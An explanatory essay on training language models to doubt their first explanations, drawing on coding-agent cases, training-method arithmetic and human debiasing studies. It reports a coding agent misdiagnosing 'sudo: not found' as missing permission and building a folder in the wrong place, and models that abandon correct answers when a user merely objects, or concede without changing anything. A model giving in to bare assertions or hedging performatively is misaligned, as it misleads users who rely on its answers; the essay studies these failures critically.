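# Can training make a language model durably skeptical of its own first explanations?

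## What it means for a model to doubt its first explanation

Language models, like people, tend to stick with the first explanation they produce and argue for it. A first explanation is the answer, diagnosis or rationale given before any review, such as why a piece of software fails or what illness fits a set of symptoms. Psychologists call much of this habit in people confirmation bias, which means seeking, reading or weighing evidence so that it favours the explanation one already holds. They have tried for decades to train people out of it, and AI researchers now apply similar methods to models. Judging whether such training works requires some idea of what success would look like, and doubtful phrasing alone is poor evidence of success.

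### One wrong diagnosis, three results of training

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent, a language model that issues commands to a computer and reads the output. Its task was to create a shared folder at /srv/shared and set access rules on it. The agent first tried sudo, a program that runs a command with administrator rights, and got the message "sudo: not found". This means only that the computer has no program called sudo, but the agent wrote that it seemed to lack sudo privileges. It then tried a line that would create the folder without sudo and, only if that succeeded, use sudo to add a user group. The same message came back, so the second step had run and the folder now existed, but the agent wrote that it lacked permission to create it. It finally created a folder in its home directory, which was the wrong place, set the rules correctly,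 and ran a check that confirmed the rules.

The agent changed its plan several times but never changed its explanation. Zhao and colleagues use the label "repairs the wrong problem" for a common and wasteful form of this, in which the agent misdiagnoses the cause and then tries one plausible fix after another for it. Revision means replacing or correcting the explanation itself because of a reason or evidence against it, so a change of plan alone does not count.

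Suppose the developer trains this agent to be more skeptical. It might learn to check its first explanation and revise it. An instruction for coding agents in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) describes a real check: predict from the hypothesis exactly which inputs should fail and which should pass, run them, and revise the hypothesis if the results disagree. If missing permission were the problem, creating the folder without sudo would fail. It succeeds, so the agent should reject that explanation.

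The agent might instead learn to write "I may be wrong about the permissions" and still build the folder in its home directory. This is performative hedging, which means expressing doubt or running checks in a way that neither reflects the model's uncertainty nor affects its conclusion. A check that would give the same result whether or not the explanation is true is also performative hedging, even if it looks diligent.

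In the third version, the agent doubts its first explanations indiscriminately. It rejects the false explanation that it lacks permission, but on the next machine, where it does lack permission, it rejects the true explanation too and looks for a missing program. All three versions of the agent could begin their review with the same sentence.

In the sudo case, one command would have settled the matter. *DistDebug-Bench* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder case, a bug in ZooKeeper, which is software that keeps a group of servers in agreement. After a restart, one server held a record that the others lacked. The bug report focuses on leader election, the procedure by which the servers choose a coordinator, and agents often search only the directory that holds the election code. The cause is outside that directory, in a shutdown routine that carries old data over into the restart.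 The agent finds plenty in the election directory that fits its explanation, because the code that would contradict it is elsewhere. Jiang and colleagues call this tunnel vision. To doubt usefully here, the agent would have to widen its search without an error message to prompt it.

### How a model writes an answer, and what training changes

A model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the prompt and the text so far. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, give the standard formula. For a prompt x and a reply made of tokens y₁ to y_T, the probability of the whole reply is

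π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁).

Once the model has written its first explanation, that explanation becomes part of the input to every later step. So does the chain of thought, the reasoning text that many models write before the final answer. The formula has no separate step to check and approve the reasoning. A sentence expressing doubt is also just more input, and it may or may not change the probabilities of what follows. Training can therefore make a model express doubt more often without making it correct its explanations more often.

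One way developers can intervene is prompting, which changes the model's input but not its weights, the numbers that determine its output probabilities. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) includes a review prompt aimed at selective doubt. The model is to assume neither that the answer is right nor that it is wrong, and to flag an error only if it finds a specific factual mistake or fallacy.

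In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect example replies and train the model's weights to raise the probability of each token in a reply, given the prompt and the reply's earlier tokens. *WildTrace* (2026) describes this as imitation of a well-crafted target response. This is a problem for self-correction because the examples usually contain somebody else's mistakes, while in use the model has to continue from text it wrote itself, including errors the examples never showed.

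Distillation trains a model on targets from a teacher model. In context distillation, the teacher is the same model given a helpful prompt. *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) defines context distillation as moving the behaviour that a prompt induces into the model's parameters. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) does this with system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation. A developer could distil the review prompt above in the same way and then delete it.

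In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, a scoring rule rates them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. One widely used version samples several replies to the same question and compares each reply's score with those of the others. Here the model does learn from its own errors, but only to the extent that they affect the score. Scoring only the final answer does not directly reward honest doubt, and Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *Confident First, Reflective Second* that it also discounts the value of being right the first time.

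### Lasting, carrying over, and meaning it

An effect that appears right after training may fade, or may be limited to the exercises that produced it. Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021), in *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, reviewed training against biases in people. To count as retention, an effect had to be measured at least two weeks after the training. To count as transfer, it had to change behaviour in realistic conditions outside the training context. Better scores on new but similar test items count only as near transfer, and the review excluded studies that had only this kind of evidence. Far transfer means that the effect carries over to different tasks and settings. For the coding agent, near transfer might mean that after learning to check its diagnosis of a file-permissions fault, it also checks its diagnosis of a network fault. Far transfer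 might mean that it also checks its reading of a contract.

The two-week test has no direct counterpart in a model, because weights left on a disk for a year give the same probabilities as before. But developers routinely train models further, and that can undo the lesson. Retention in a model therefore means how much of the effect remains after further training on something else. An instruction in a prompt has no retention in this sense, since its effect ends when the prompt is removed.

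A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so about four in five of the diagnoses it gives with 80 percent confidence are correct. *CritiCal* (2025) has a teacher model judge whether a student's stated confidence is appropriate, too high or too low. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) examines the probabilities inside the model instead of the confidence it writes down. Adding "I may be wrong" to every reply does not help the reader tell which replies to distrust. But calibration does not guarantee revision either, since a model could attach an accurate 60 percent confidence to each of its explanations and never replace one.

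### The arithmetic of useful doubt

Let a be the share of first answers that are right. Let the repair rate ρ be the share of wrong first answers that review turns into right ones, and the break rate δ the share of right first answers that review turns into wrong ones. After review, the right answers consist of those that were right and survived, a(1 − δ), and those that were wrong and got fixed, (1 − a)ρ:

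final accuracy = a(1 − δ) + (1 − a)ρ.

*Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) gives the same equation in terms of the chance of keeping a right answer instead of the break rate. Review raises accuracy only if it repairs more answers than it breaks ((1 − a)ρ > aδ).

Suppose 80% of a model's first answers are right (a = 0.8), and review fixes 30% of the wrong answers (ρ = 0.3) but breaks 10% of the right ones (δ = 0.1). Out of 1,000 questions, the model first gets 800 right and 200 wrong. Review then fixes 60 answers and breaks 80, which leaves 780 right and lowers accuracy from 0.80 to 0.78. Accuracy falls even though the fix rate is three times the break rate, because the model starts with four times as many right answers as wrong ones.

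Rearranging the condition shows that review helps exactly when first-answer accuracy is below ρ/(ρ + δ), a rule stated in Lee's *Room to Reconsider* (2026). In the example that threshold is 0.3/0.4, or 0.75, and the model started above it. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) derives that if the two rates stay constant over many rounds, accuracy settles at the same fraction, whatever the starting point. With repeated review, the model in the example would fall from 0.80 to 0.78 to 0.768 and on towards 0.75. A weaker model with the same two rates, starting at 0.50, would climb towards 0.75. Constant rates are a strong assumption, since the errors that survive one review may well be harder to find in the next.

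The condition is equivalent to ρ/δ > a/(1 − a). The right-hand side is the odds that a first answer is correct, which grow quickly as models improve.

| First-answer accuracy | Repair rate must exceed break rate by a factor of | Highest break rate that does no harm if ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.300 |
| 0.80 | 4 | 0.075 |
| 0.90 | 9 | 0.033 |
| 0.95 | 19 | 0.016 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 0.003 |

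Doubt can improve the accuracy of a model that is right half the time, even if it also makes the model abandon many right answers. If a model is right 99 times in 100, doubt lowers its accuracy once it spoils more than about three right answers in a thousand, so the same training that helped the first model would harm this one.

One way around this is to review fewer answers. In the formula, a is the accuracy of the answers under review, and a calibrated model can lower it by picking out the answers it is less sure of. Suppose the model in the example reviews just 250 of its 1,000 answers, and only half of those 250 are right. With the same repair and break rates, review fixes about 38 wrong answers and breaks about 13 right ones. Accuracy now rises from 0.80 to 0.825 because the model reviews answers where errors are common.

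The two rates also roughly distinguish the three outcomes of training. Performative hedging leaves both near zero, however doubtful the reply sounds. Indiscriminate doubt raises both. At the extreme, a model that reverses every answer to a yes-or-no question has repair and break rates of 1 and a final accuracy of 1 − a. Useful revision needs a high repair rate and a break rate low enough, given the model's initial accuracy, that revision fixes more answers than it breaks.

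A high repair rate alone therefore doesn't show that a model has examined its first answer. A model could ignore that answer and simply try again. If every question is equally hard, the two attempts are independent, and the model is 80 percent accurate on each attempt, it will "repair" 80 percent of its errors and break 20 percent of its right answers, leaving its accuracy unchanged. Some apparent repairs also occur because the grading software could not parse the first answer but could parse the second. *The Calibration Floor* separates these cases from real changes in content.

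### Doubting oneself and giving in

So far, the reason to reconsider has come from the problem itself, but in conversation it often comes from a user who objects. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) describes a familiar pattern in which the model answers a factual question correctly, the user replies that the answer is wrong, and the model agrees. This harms the user, who already doubted the right answer and so is unlikely to notice that the model was wrong to withdraw it.

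Agreeing with an objection is often right, so agreement alone doesn't show that a model has given in rather than honestly revised its view. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, say that a model gives in when it gives a user's bare assertion more weight than the assertion warrants as evidence. Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, similarly say that a model panders when its expressed support for a claim follows the user's apparent stance more than the user's new evidence justifies. A patient who accepts a doctor's diagnosis is not pandering, because the diagnosis is evidence.

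A user might tell the coding agent, "No, that isn't a permissions problem," or might paste in a directory listing that shows /srv/shared already exists. Dropping the explanation because of the listing is revision. An agent that drops it because of the remark alone also gets rid of a false explanation this time, but it will give in just as readily when its diagnosis is right.

Shapira and colleagues accordingly judge a revision by the support available when the model made it, not by whether the new answer turned out correct, since good evidence can point the wrong way and an unsupported assertion can be true. The repair and break rates differ from this standard because they count only outcomes. Over many cases, they show whether a habit of review does more good than harm, but they cannot show what drove any single change. Lee applies the break-even rule to answers that models give after a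 user asks "Are you sure?", so the same formula covers both self-doubt and giving in to the user.

Such a challenge carries no evidence, but it can still be useful if it leads the model to recheck and find a reason of its own. The kind of doubt worth training makes an answer change with the evidence, whoever presents it, while a model that is giving in changes its answer to follow the user's stance, whichever way the user leans. Lee also tracks replies that open with "You're right" or an apology and then keep a correct original answer. These are the conversational form of performative hedging, since the concession doesn't change the conclusion.

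## What people are told to do against their first explanation

People can go on believing an explanation after learning that someone invented the evidence for it. Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980), in *Perseverance of Social Theories*, gave Stanford students two case files, one on a successful firefighter and one on a failure. Each file included the man's answers to a test of whether he preferred risky or cautious choices. In some students' files the risk-taker had succeeded, and in others' the cautious man had. The experimenters then admitted that they had made up the files, had handed out the two versions at random and did not know the true relationship. They then asked the students to say, anonymously, what they personally believed.

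In the second of two experiments, 60 students estimated how often good and bad firefighters would pick the risky option on new test items. Among students who never heard that the files were fake, the average estimates for the two versions differed by 80.6 percentage points. Among those who heard it, the gap was 36.0 points if they had not first written an explanation of the pattern and 67.6 points if they had, so writing an explanation nearly doubled the gap that remained. Each group had only ten students, and the effect of explaining was not statistically significant on one of the three measures of belief, though it was on all three combined.

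Anderson and colleagues think a causal story persists because it no longer depends on the data that prompted it. Some students imagined a brave firefighter saving people from a burning building while a timid colleague stood by. Others imagined a careful firefighter weighing the danger while a reckless one rushed in. Both stories are easy to make up, and both still sound right without the files that prompted them.

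Holding on to a belief is sometimes reasonable. A fictitious case can draw attention to a real mechanism, and a theory with years of support shouldn't be abandoned at the first challenge. But chance alone decided which files each student read, and the resulting beliefs contradicted each other, so at least one group was wrong to keep its belief. Anderson and colleagues proposed having people explain the opposite result as well, a remedy that others took up.

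### Fairness, opposites and reasons against

*Considering the Opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) compared an obvious instruction, to be fair, with a more specific one in two experiments with 150 people. In one experiment, people with views on the death penalty judged research on whether it deters murder. The researchers asked some to be as objective and unbiased as they could, and others to consider whether they would have rated a study the same way if it had reached the opposite conclusion. The other experiment examined how people test an impression of someone's personality, which they tend to do by looking for signs that fit it.

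In both experiments, asking people to consider the opposite reduced bias more than asking them to be fair. A wish to please the researchers is unlikely to explain this, since the appeal to fairness made the result the researchers wanted more obvious. More probably, people who judge unfairly already think they are being fair, so the appeal gives them nothing new to do, while asking about the opposite result gives them a comparison to make. Lord and colleagues also reduced bias without any instruction, by using materials that made the opposite possibility more noticeable.

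People are also told to give reasons against their own answer. In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) used general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, such as whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome. Participants chose an answer and gave the probability, from 50 to 100 percent, that it was right. In the first experiment, 68 people answered ten questions this way and another ten after writing down every reason they could find for and against both answers. Their average confidence exceeded their share of correct answers by 9.1 percentage points without the written reasons and by 2.8 points with them.

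To test reasons for and against separately, the second experiment had participants choose an answer, write one reason for it, one against it or one of each, and then state their confidence. The table compares these results with each group's earlier answers, given without reasons. Calibration error is the average squared gap between stated confidence and the share of correct answers, so lower is better.

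| Reason requested | Correct answers | Overconfidence, in points | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| For the chosen answer | 62.4% → 62.2% | 9.8 → 9.4 | 0.020 → 0.018 |
| Against it | 63.8% → 65.3% | 7.4 → 5.2 | 0.015 → 0.009 |
| One of each | 64.5% → 64.6% | 6.7 → 5.7 | 0.012 → 0.006 |

Asking people for a reason supporting their answer had no effect, presumably because they look for one anyway. This also suggests that extra effort alone would not have helped. Only the group that wrote just a reason against its answer improved by a statistically significant amount. Koriat and colleagues suggest that people who had to write both reasons often produced a weak objection that merely qualified the supporting one. They may be right, but calibration error fell by 0.006 both in that group and in the group that wrote only a reason against, so the evidence for leaving out the supporting reason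 is thin.

People found the task hard. Koriat and colleagues excluded 11 of the 66 participants in the "against" group because they had written only or mostly reasons in favour, although the improvement remained significant with them included. The group's share of correct answers rose by only 1.5 points, which could be chance. Writing a reason against an answer helped people judge how far to trust it, but the experiment gives little evidence that it helped them find a better one.

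### Explaining another outcome

The opposite is only one alternative, and sometimes an implausible one. In *Multiple Explanation*, Hirt and Markman (1995) asked whether considering any other outcome would also work. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?*, a review of such methods, describes a version in which participants read information about firefighters that showed no link between a taste for risk and success in the job. Some participants then explained why one particular link might exist, such as risk-takers failing more often. Others explained that link and then a second possibility, such as there being no link at all. Those who explained two possibilities estimated the relationship in the data more accurately. In a follow-up, the second explanation helped only if people found it believable.

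The same review gives three accounts of why this works. People may settle on a position between the two stories, or they may feel less certain and move toward the middle of the scale. They may also imagine each outcome and judge it by how easily it comes to mind. The first two would be a poor basis for revision, because they move people away from extreme answers whether or not those answers are right. The finding about believability suggests that people don't simply average the explanations they are given. But ease of imagining is an unreliable guide to truth, as the firefighter stories show.

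Siebert and Siebert (2023), in *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation*, tested counter-explanation on people who still held a discredited belief. They gave 366 participants false information that risk-taking firefighters do better, then retracted it. After the retraction, 251 still leaned towards the false claim by more than a set margin. On a seven-point scale, these participants had moved from about 4.0 at the start to about 5.3 after the retraction. The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups.

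A group that did nothing further stayed at 5.25. Participants who wrote an explanation for the opposite claim fell to 4.78, and those who read a short text about the bias fell to 4.73. Those who read arguments the researchers had written for the opposite claim returned to 3.87, about where they began. Siebert and Siebert suspect that some people asked to write their own arguments could not think of good ones or did not try hard.

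Giving people the arguments was far more effective than asking for them, but it requires someone else to know which belief is false. No group received true information, so the experiment could not show how many correct beliefs people would have abandoned after reading the same arguments. In the terms used earlier, it measured something like a repair rate but no break rate. The participants also had little stake in the topic, and the researchers measured the effect immediately.

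### Explaining how something works

Another instruction is to explain the mechanism. In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002), Rozenblit and Keil had people rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, locks and flush toilets. Participants rated themselves lower after writing out, step by step, how a device works. Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth, and found it weaker for facts, procedures and the plots of films. People who can use a lock and name its parts easily think they know how it works, and they notice the gaps when they have to connect one step to the next.

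Fernbach and colleagues (2013) reported that people also took less extreme positions on a political policy after explaining how it would produce its effects. In three replications by Crawford and Ruscio (2021), participants again admitted to understanding less after trying to explain, but their positions did not become more moderate. Their doubt was probably sincere rather than performative hedging. Discovering that one can't explain a policy is a reason to be less sure of its effects, but it does not by itself supply a better view.

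### Wason's 2-4-6 task

The instructions so far concern evidence that people already have or can recall. Peter Wason's 1960 experiment examined how they look for more. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) summarises it. Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2-4-6 obeyed a hidden rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other triples. He told them whether each triple fit the rule. Participants wrote down why they had chosen each triple, which let him infer their hypothesis at the time. They could announce a rule at any point and continue if it was wrong. The session ended when they found the rule, gave up or reached 45 minutes.

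The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. A typical first guess is "numbers going up by two". Someone who then tries 8-10-12 and 20-22-24 is told yes both times and grows more confident, although neither triple could have exposed the mistake. Trying 1-2-3 does expose it, because the answer would be no if the guess were right, and it is yes.

Wason divided the number of tests that contradicted a participant's current hypothesis by the number that fitted it. This ratio averaged 1.79 for the six people whose first announcement was right and 0.24 for those whose first announcement was wrong. Among the people who failed at first, the ratio was 0.50 for those who succeeded on their second announcement and 0.19 for those who did not. Eventually, 21 of the 29 participants found the rule.

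These are correlations, and six people are too few to support a firm conclusion. Contradicting tests may have led these people to the rule, or people who could think of several possible rules may have found such tests easier to devise.

Klayman and Ha (1987) raised a deeper objection in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*. Testing cases that should fit a hypothesis, which they called a positive test strategy, is often a good way to find out that it is wrong. It fails in Wason's task because the true rule is much broader than the guesses people make. The triple 2-4-6 is also consistent with other pairings of guess and rule:

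| Current guess | True rule | Can a fitting test refute the guess? | Can a contradicting test refute it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes up by two | Increasing | No | Yes: 1-2-3 gets a yes |
| Increasing | Goes up by two | Yes: 1-2-3 gets a no | No |
| Goes up by two | All even | Yes: 1-3-5 gets a no | Yes: 2-8-4 gets a yes |

When both kinds of test can refute a guess, the better choice depends on what share of cases the guess and the true rule cover. Suppose each covers a share p of all possible cases, and a share o falls under both. A randomly chosen fitting test refutes the guess with probability (p − o)/p, and a randomly chosen contradicting test does so with probability (p − o)/(1 − p). The fitting test is therefore more likely to refute the guess whenever p is below one half.

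Suppose ten of a machine's 1,000 parts are faulty, and an engineer suspects ten parts and is right about six. Checking a suspected part has a four in ten chance of exposing a mistake in the engineer's list, while checking one of the other 990 parts has a four in 990 chance. Many everyday searches for a cause are more like this one than like Wason's puzzle.

A low ratio is thus evidence of a poor search only when the truth is likely to be broader than the guess. More generally, what matters is whether the hypothesis could fail the test. The coding agent that thought it lacked permission could have checked by trying to create the folder without sudo. Klayman and Ha would call this a positive test, because the agent's explanation implied that the attempt would fail. The attempt would have succeeded, which would have refuted the explanation at once.

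Two instructions help people with Wason's version. In Dual-Goal, which Gale and Ball studied, the participant looks for two rules instead of one. Triples that obey the hidden rule are called DAX and all others MED, and the experimenter answers "DAX" or "MED" instead of yes or no. A person who believes that DAX means "going up by two" now has a reason to propose 1-2-3, as an example of MED. The experimenter replies "DAX", which shows that the belief is wrong. People therefore test their first idea by trying to confirm a second one, without being asked to attack the first.

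Branchini and colleagues' Think-in-Opposites instruction has participants pick one property of the previous triple and build a new triple that is opposite in that respect. Starting from 2-4-6, a participant might reverse the order and try 6-4-2. The answer is no, which suggests that order matters. Replacing the equal steps with unequal ones gives 2-4-9. The answer is yes, which rules out "going up by two". People told to disprove their hypothesis may not know where to find a counterexample, and this method gives them a way to look for one. Jhaveri and colleagues have since adapted both instructions for language models.

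Instructions about testing can also help outside number puzzles. In *Reducing the causal illusion*, people chose when to give a treatment in order to learn whether it worked. Someone who treats nearly every case has few untreated cases to compare them with. An instruction that stressed this comparison led people to treat fewer cases when treatment was plentiful, but made no significant difference when it was scarce.

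### Where the instructions fail

Asking people for more alternatives can increase their bias. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002), in *When Debiasing Backfires*, studied hindsight bias, the tendency to think after an event that its outcome was predictable. They asked people to list either two or ten ways the event could have turned out differently. Listing ten increased the bias. People who struggle to find a tenth alternative seem to take the difficulty as a sign that the alternatives are far-fetched. Participants in Koriat and colleagues' first experiment benefited from having to list every reason they could find, but they could stop when they ran out, and they gave about three reasons per question on average.

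Most of the evidence also comes from laboratories. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias to Improve Organizational Decisions* (Fasolo, Heard and Scopelliti, 2024) reviewed 32 experiments on methods meant to correct bias in the decision-maker's own thinking. Of these, 23 took place in a laboratory and five in the field. Arguing against one's initial belief was the most common thinking strategy taught in such studies.

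Results in applied settings vary. In a study of anchoring, the influence of a number on a later estimate, Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found that experts were less swayed by a suggested value after listing arguments against it. In *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection*, considering the opposite lowered a supplier's inflated cost ratings from 6.21 to 5.75 but had no significant effect on its service ratings. In *Interventions to Mitigate Bias in Social Work Decision-Making*, Featherston, Shlonsky and colleagues (2019) found only one social work study of the technique, which reported no effect on decisions.

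The largest of these applied tests involved 481 American lawyers with real cases awaiting trial. Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues (2010), in *Insightful or Wishful*, asked each lawyer for a minimum goal in the case and the probability of achieving it. They asked 212 of them to say first why they might fail. Average confidence was 64.3 percent with or without that request, but the lawyers met their goals in about 57 percent of cases.

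Considering why an answer might be wrong can help even if average confidence does not change. In Koriat and colleagues' second experiment, students who wrote a reason against their answer lowered their average confidence by only about one point, but their confidence became a better guide to which answers were right. Lawyers who gave estimates above 60 percent were overconfident whether or not they had considered failure first. The exercise improved only estimates of 45 percent or less, which were too pessimistic without it and well calibrated with it.

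Eighteen of the lawyers in the "reasons" group would not name any way they might lose. Across the study, those who gave reasons usually began with the facts of the case, the judge or jury, or the witnesses. Only about 3 percent began with the skill, preparation or experience of the lawyers on either side.

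## How long human debiasing training lasts and how far it carries

Most of the experiments described so far tested people within minutes of giving them an instruction. Training has the harder aim of getting people to keep questioning their first explanations weeks later, on different problems, without being asked. Few researchers have checked whether training achieves this. Korteling and colleagues screened 52 articles on training against cognitive biases (systematic errors of judgment, such as confirmation bias). Only 12 met the review's two-week standard for retention, and only one of those also met its standard for transfer.

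Those 12 articles are also narrow in scope. Eleven tested computer games or videos, mostly against the same six biases, and none followed people for more than 12 weeks. Korteling and colleagues think researchers need to follow trainees for at least a year. They also say other researchers may have tested retention, found no lasting effect and never published the results.

### Lectures, videos and games

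Telling people about a bias is the simplest training, but its gains tend to shrink. In a trial that Korteling and colleagues summarise, Lee and colleagues compared a slideshow lecture, a game, and the two together. After four weeks, the gains from the lecture or the game alone had diminished significantly, while people given both kept their gains. Aczel and colleagues taught some people the definitions of biases and ways to avoid them, and taught others to recognise the same bias in analogous situations. Only the training in analogies had an effect four weeks later, and only on a combined score for four statistical errors, such as trusting small samples too much.

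Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015), in *Debiasing Decisions*, compared videos with games in two experiments funded by an American intelligence research agency. In the first, 243 people in Pittsburgh completed a laboratory session in which they were randomly assigned to watch a 30-minute video or play a computer game for about an hour. Both dealt with confirmation bias, the fundamental attribution error (explaining what people do by their character when their situation explains it) and the bias blind spot (thinking oneself less biased than one's peers).

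The video defined each bias, showed actors committing it and suggested ways to avoid it. In the game, *Missing: The Pursuit of Terry Hughes*, the player looks for a vanished neighbour and makes judgments from incomplete evidence. After each of three levels, the player learns how much bias those judgments showed and then works through practice problems with immediate feedback. In one problem, a cake made with margarine, honey and brown flour turns out well, and the player must test whether the honey was responsible. The game teaches the player to replace the honey with sugar and keep the other ingredients the same. If the new cake is just as good, the honey wasn't the reason.

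Participants took tests of all three biases before the training and immediately after it. Eight weeks later, 196 of them took the tests again online. The table gives the drop in bias as d, the average change divided by a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores vary). Researchers usually call a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| Bias | Game: same day → 8 weeks | Video: same day → 8 weeks |
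|---|---|---|
| Confirmation bias | 1.09 → 0.58 | 0.38 → 0.26 |
| Fundamental attribution error | 1.12 → 0.72 | 0.38 → 0.52 |
| Bias blind spot | 0.98 → 0.89 | 0.49 → 0.49 |

The game did better than the video on every bias, both on the day of training and eight weeks later. By then, its effect on confirmation bias had fallen by about half but was still medium-sized.

Morewedge and colleagues also tested for near transfer, using six forms of confirmation bias, of which the game taught three. At eight weeks, bias had dropped by 0.24 on the taught forms and 0.65 on the untaught ones, and the two sets did not differ significantly after adjusting for starting scores. Players had apparently learned more than how to solve three kinds of puzzle. This evidence is a little weaker because two papers disagree about which forms the game taught. *Debiasing Decisions* cites a logic problem that Wason published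 in 1968 among the untaught forms, but Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, describe it as one of the three that the same game teaches.

The second experiment tested a new game and video on three other biases and followed people for 12 weeks. This time the video worked nearly as well as the game, with an overall d at 12 weeks of 1.07 for the video and 1.16 for the game. The advantage of games therefore depends on the bias. It seems clearest for confirmation bias, since Korteling and colleagues list three further articles in which a training video did not reduce it.

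Neither experiment had an untrained group, so some of the improvement may have come from taking similar tests repeatedly. Rhodes and colleagues checked for this by showing some people a video that had nothing to do with bias. Eight weeks later, those people were less biased than they had been right after watching. Practice on the tests can inflate the before-and-after figures in the table, but it can't explain why people who played the games improved more than people who watched the video.

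### Courses in statistics, critical thinking and forecasting

Some training teaches a general rule of reasoning instead of naming a bias. In *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems*, Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986) gave people brief lessons on the law of large numbers, the rule that large samples are a better guide than small ones. Afterwards people reasoned statistically about everyday problems more often and better. Fong and colleagues think this works because people already have a rough, intuitive version of the rule that they can apply to any subject.

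A rule like this can replace a first explanation. When a sports star follows a brilliant first season with an ordinary second one, people readily think of fame or complacency. Someone who thinks statistically considers that the first season was partly luck. *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases* (Bishop, Feltz and Conway, 2026) reports that in the 1986 research, an undergraduate statistics class improved answers to two such sports problems by 0.26 to 0.48 standard deviations.

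Fong and Nisbett argued in 1991 that such training works largely regardless of the subject in which people learn the rule. Ploger and Wilson (1991), in *Statistical Reasoning*, replied that the improvement was real but most college students still did not apply their training to the example problems. Both can be true, since a minority who learn a great deal can raise the average. Longer education may do more. Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett, in *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning*, compared graduate students in law, medicine, psychology and chemistry, and found that training in psychology and medicine had large effects.

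The longest follow-up comes from Bishop and colleagues, who studied a semester-long critical thinking class in a philosophy department. The class taught five rules, including not to infer a cause from a correlation alone and not to let money already spent justify spending more. The teacher introduced each rule with an easy case. For the correlation rule, the case was someone who eats chocolate, gets acne the next day and blames the chocolate. Students agreed on the rule, learned a jingle for it ("Causal arguments have holes if they don't have controls"), and then spent the rest of the semester spotting where it applied. Practice questions mixed the rules together and covered topics as different as exercise plans and capital punishment. When students missed a case, the teacher reminded them of the rule they had already accepted.

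Before and after the semester, 113 students from this class and 284 from other philosophy classes rated how strongly a set of facts supported a conclusion, from 1 (no reason) to 7 (very strong reason). In one item, a country passes an anti-crime law, crime falls by 3 percent over two years, and the conclusion is that the law worked. Trained students became much harder to persuade on four of the five rules, while the others hardly changed. Both groups already did well on the fifth rule, which concerned the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of bad luck makes good luck more likely.

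Bishop and colleagues also included two reasonable arguments, to test whether the class had merely taught students to distrust everything. The study therefore measures something like both a repair rate and a break rate. By the end of the semester, trained students rated the four weak arguments between 1.9 and 4.1 points lower than untrained students. They rated the two reasonable ones only about 0.3 and 0.2 points lower, and the change on these was not significant.

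Sixteen months later, 94 students answered new questions. The trained students still rated the weak arguments between 1.1 and 2.6 points lower than the untrained students did. They also rated the reasonable arguments 0.5 and 0.7 points lower, so they may have become slightly too doubtful in general, or just more cautious. Only 28 of the 94 had taken the class, which is too few to settle this. Students had also chosen their own classes, and the new questions used the same format as the old ones, so the study shows long retention but little about far transfer. It did not test confirmation bias.

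Forecasting tests training differently, because forecasts can eventually be checked against what happens. Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Developing Expert Political Judgment*, studied four years of tournaments in which volunteers estimated the probability of world events. Less than an hour of training in probability and common biases made forecasters 6 to 11 percent more accurate than those without training. However, the participants knew their judgment was being scored and made many forecasts, so they had constant reminders of what they had learned.

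### A test that nobody announced

Daniel Kahneman, one of the founders of research on cognitive biases, thought such reminders were essential. *Rewiring decision-making* (Sellier, Morewedge and Scopelliti, 2024) quotes a 2018 interview in which he said that long training might help people reason when something prompts them to, but that "the world doesn't provide cues", and most people forget the rules in the heat of an argument. If he is right, a questionnaire about bias overstates how much training helps people in ordinary situations, because the questionnaire is itself a cue.

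The 2019 field experiment by Sellier and colleagues removed that cue. The business school HEC Paris offered students in three graduate programmes a free session of *Missing*, the game described above, and told them that it could improve their managerial decision-making. Students booked a session within a 20-day period. Each student also had to solve a business case in a regular class. The syllabus did not mention the case, different staff ran the class and the game, and the researchers explained the link only when everyone had finished. They analysed 290 students who were sure they had not seen the case before. Of these, 182 solved it after playing the game and 108 solved it before.

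The case puts the student in charge of a motor racing team on a cold day. The team can race and risk an expensive engine failure, or withdraw at a guaranteed cost. The story and the possible winnings favour racing. A chart of the temperatures at which the engine failed in the past shows no clear pattern by itself. A second chart, drawn to a different scale, shows the temperatures of the races without a failure. Only a student who compares the two can see that the engine is almost certain to fail in this cold. The case is modelled on the 1986 decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger.

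Of the untrained students, 72.2 percent chose to race, compared with 58.8 percent of the trained ones. The difference of 13.4 percentage points is a relative reduction of 19 percent (13.4 divided by 72.2), the figure in the journal's current abstract for *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*. The accepted manuscript and the article as first typeset gave 29 percent, which does not match the percentages they report. The net share of students whose decision changed is closer to 13 percent, but Korteling and colleagues treat the 19 percent as the share in whom the training transferred, and call that share low.

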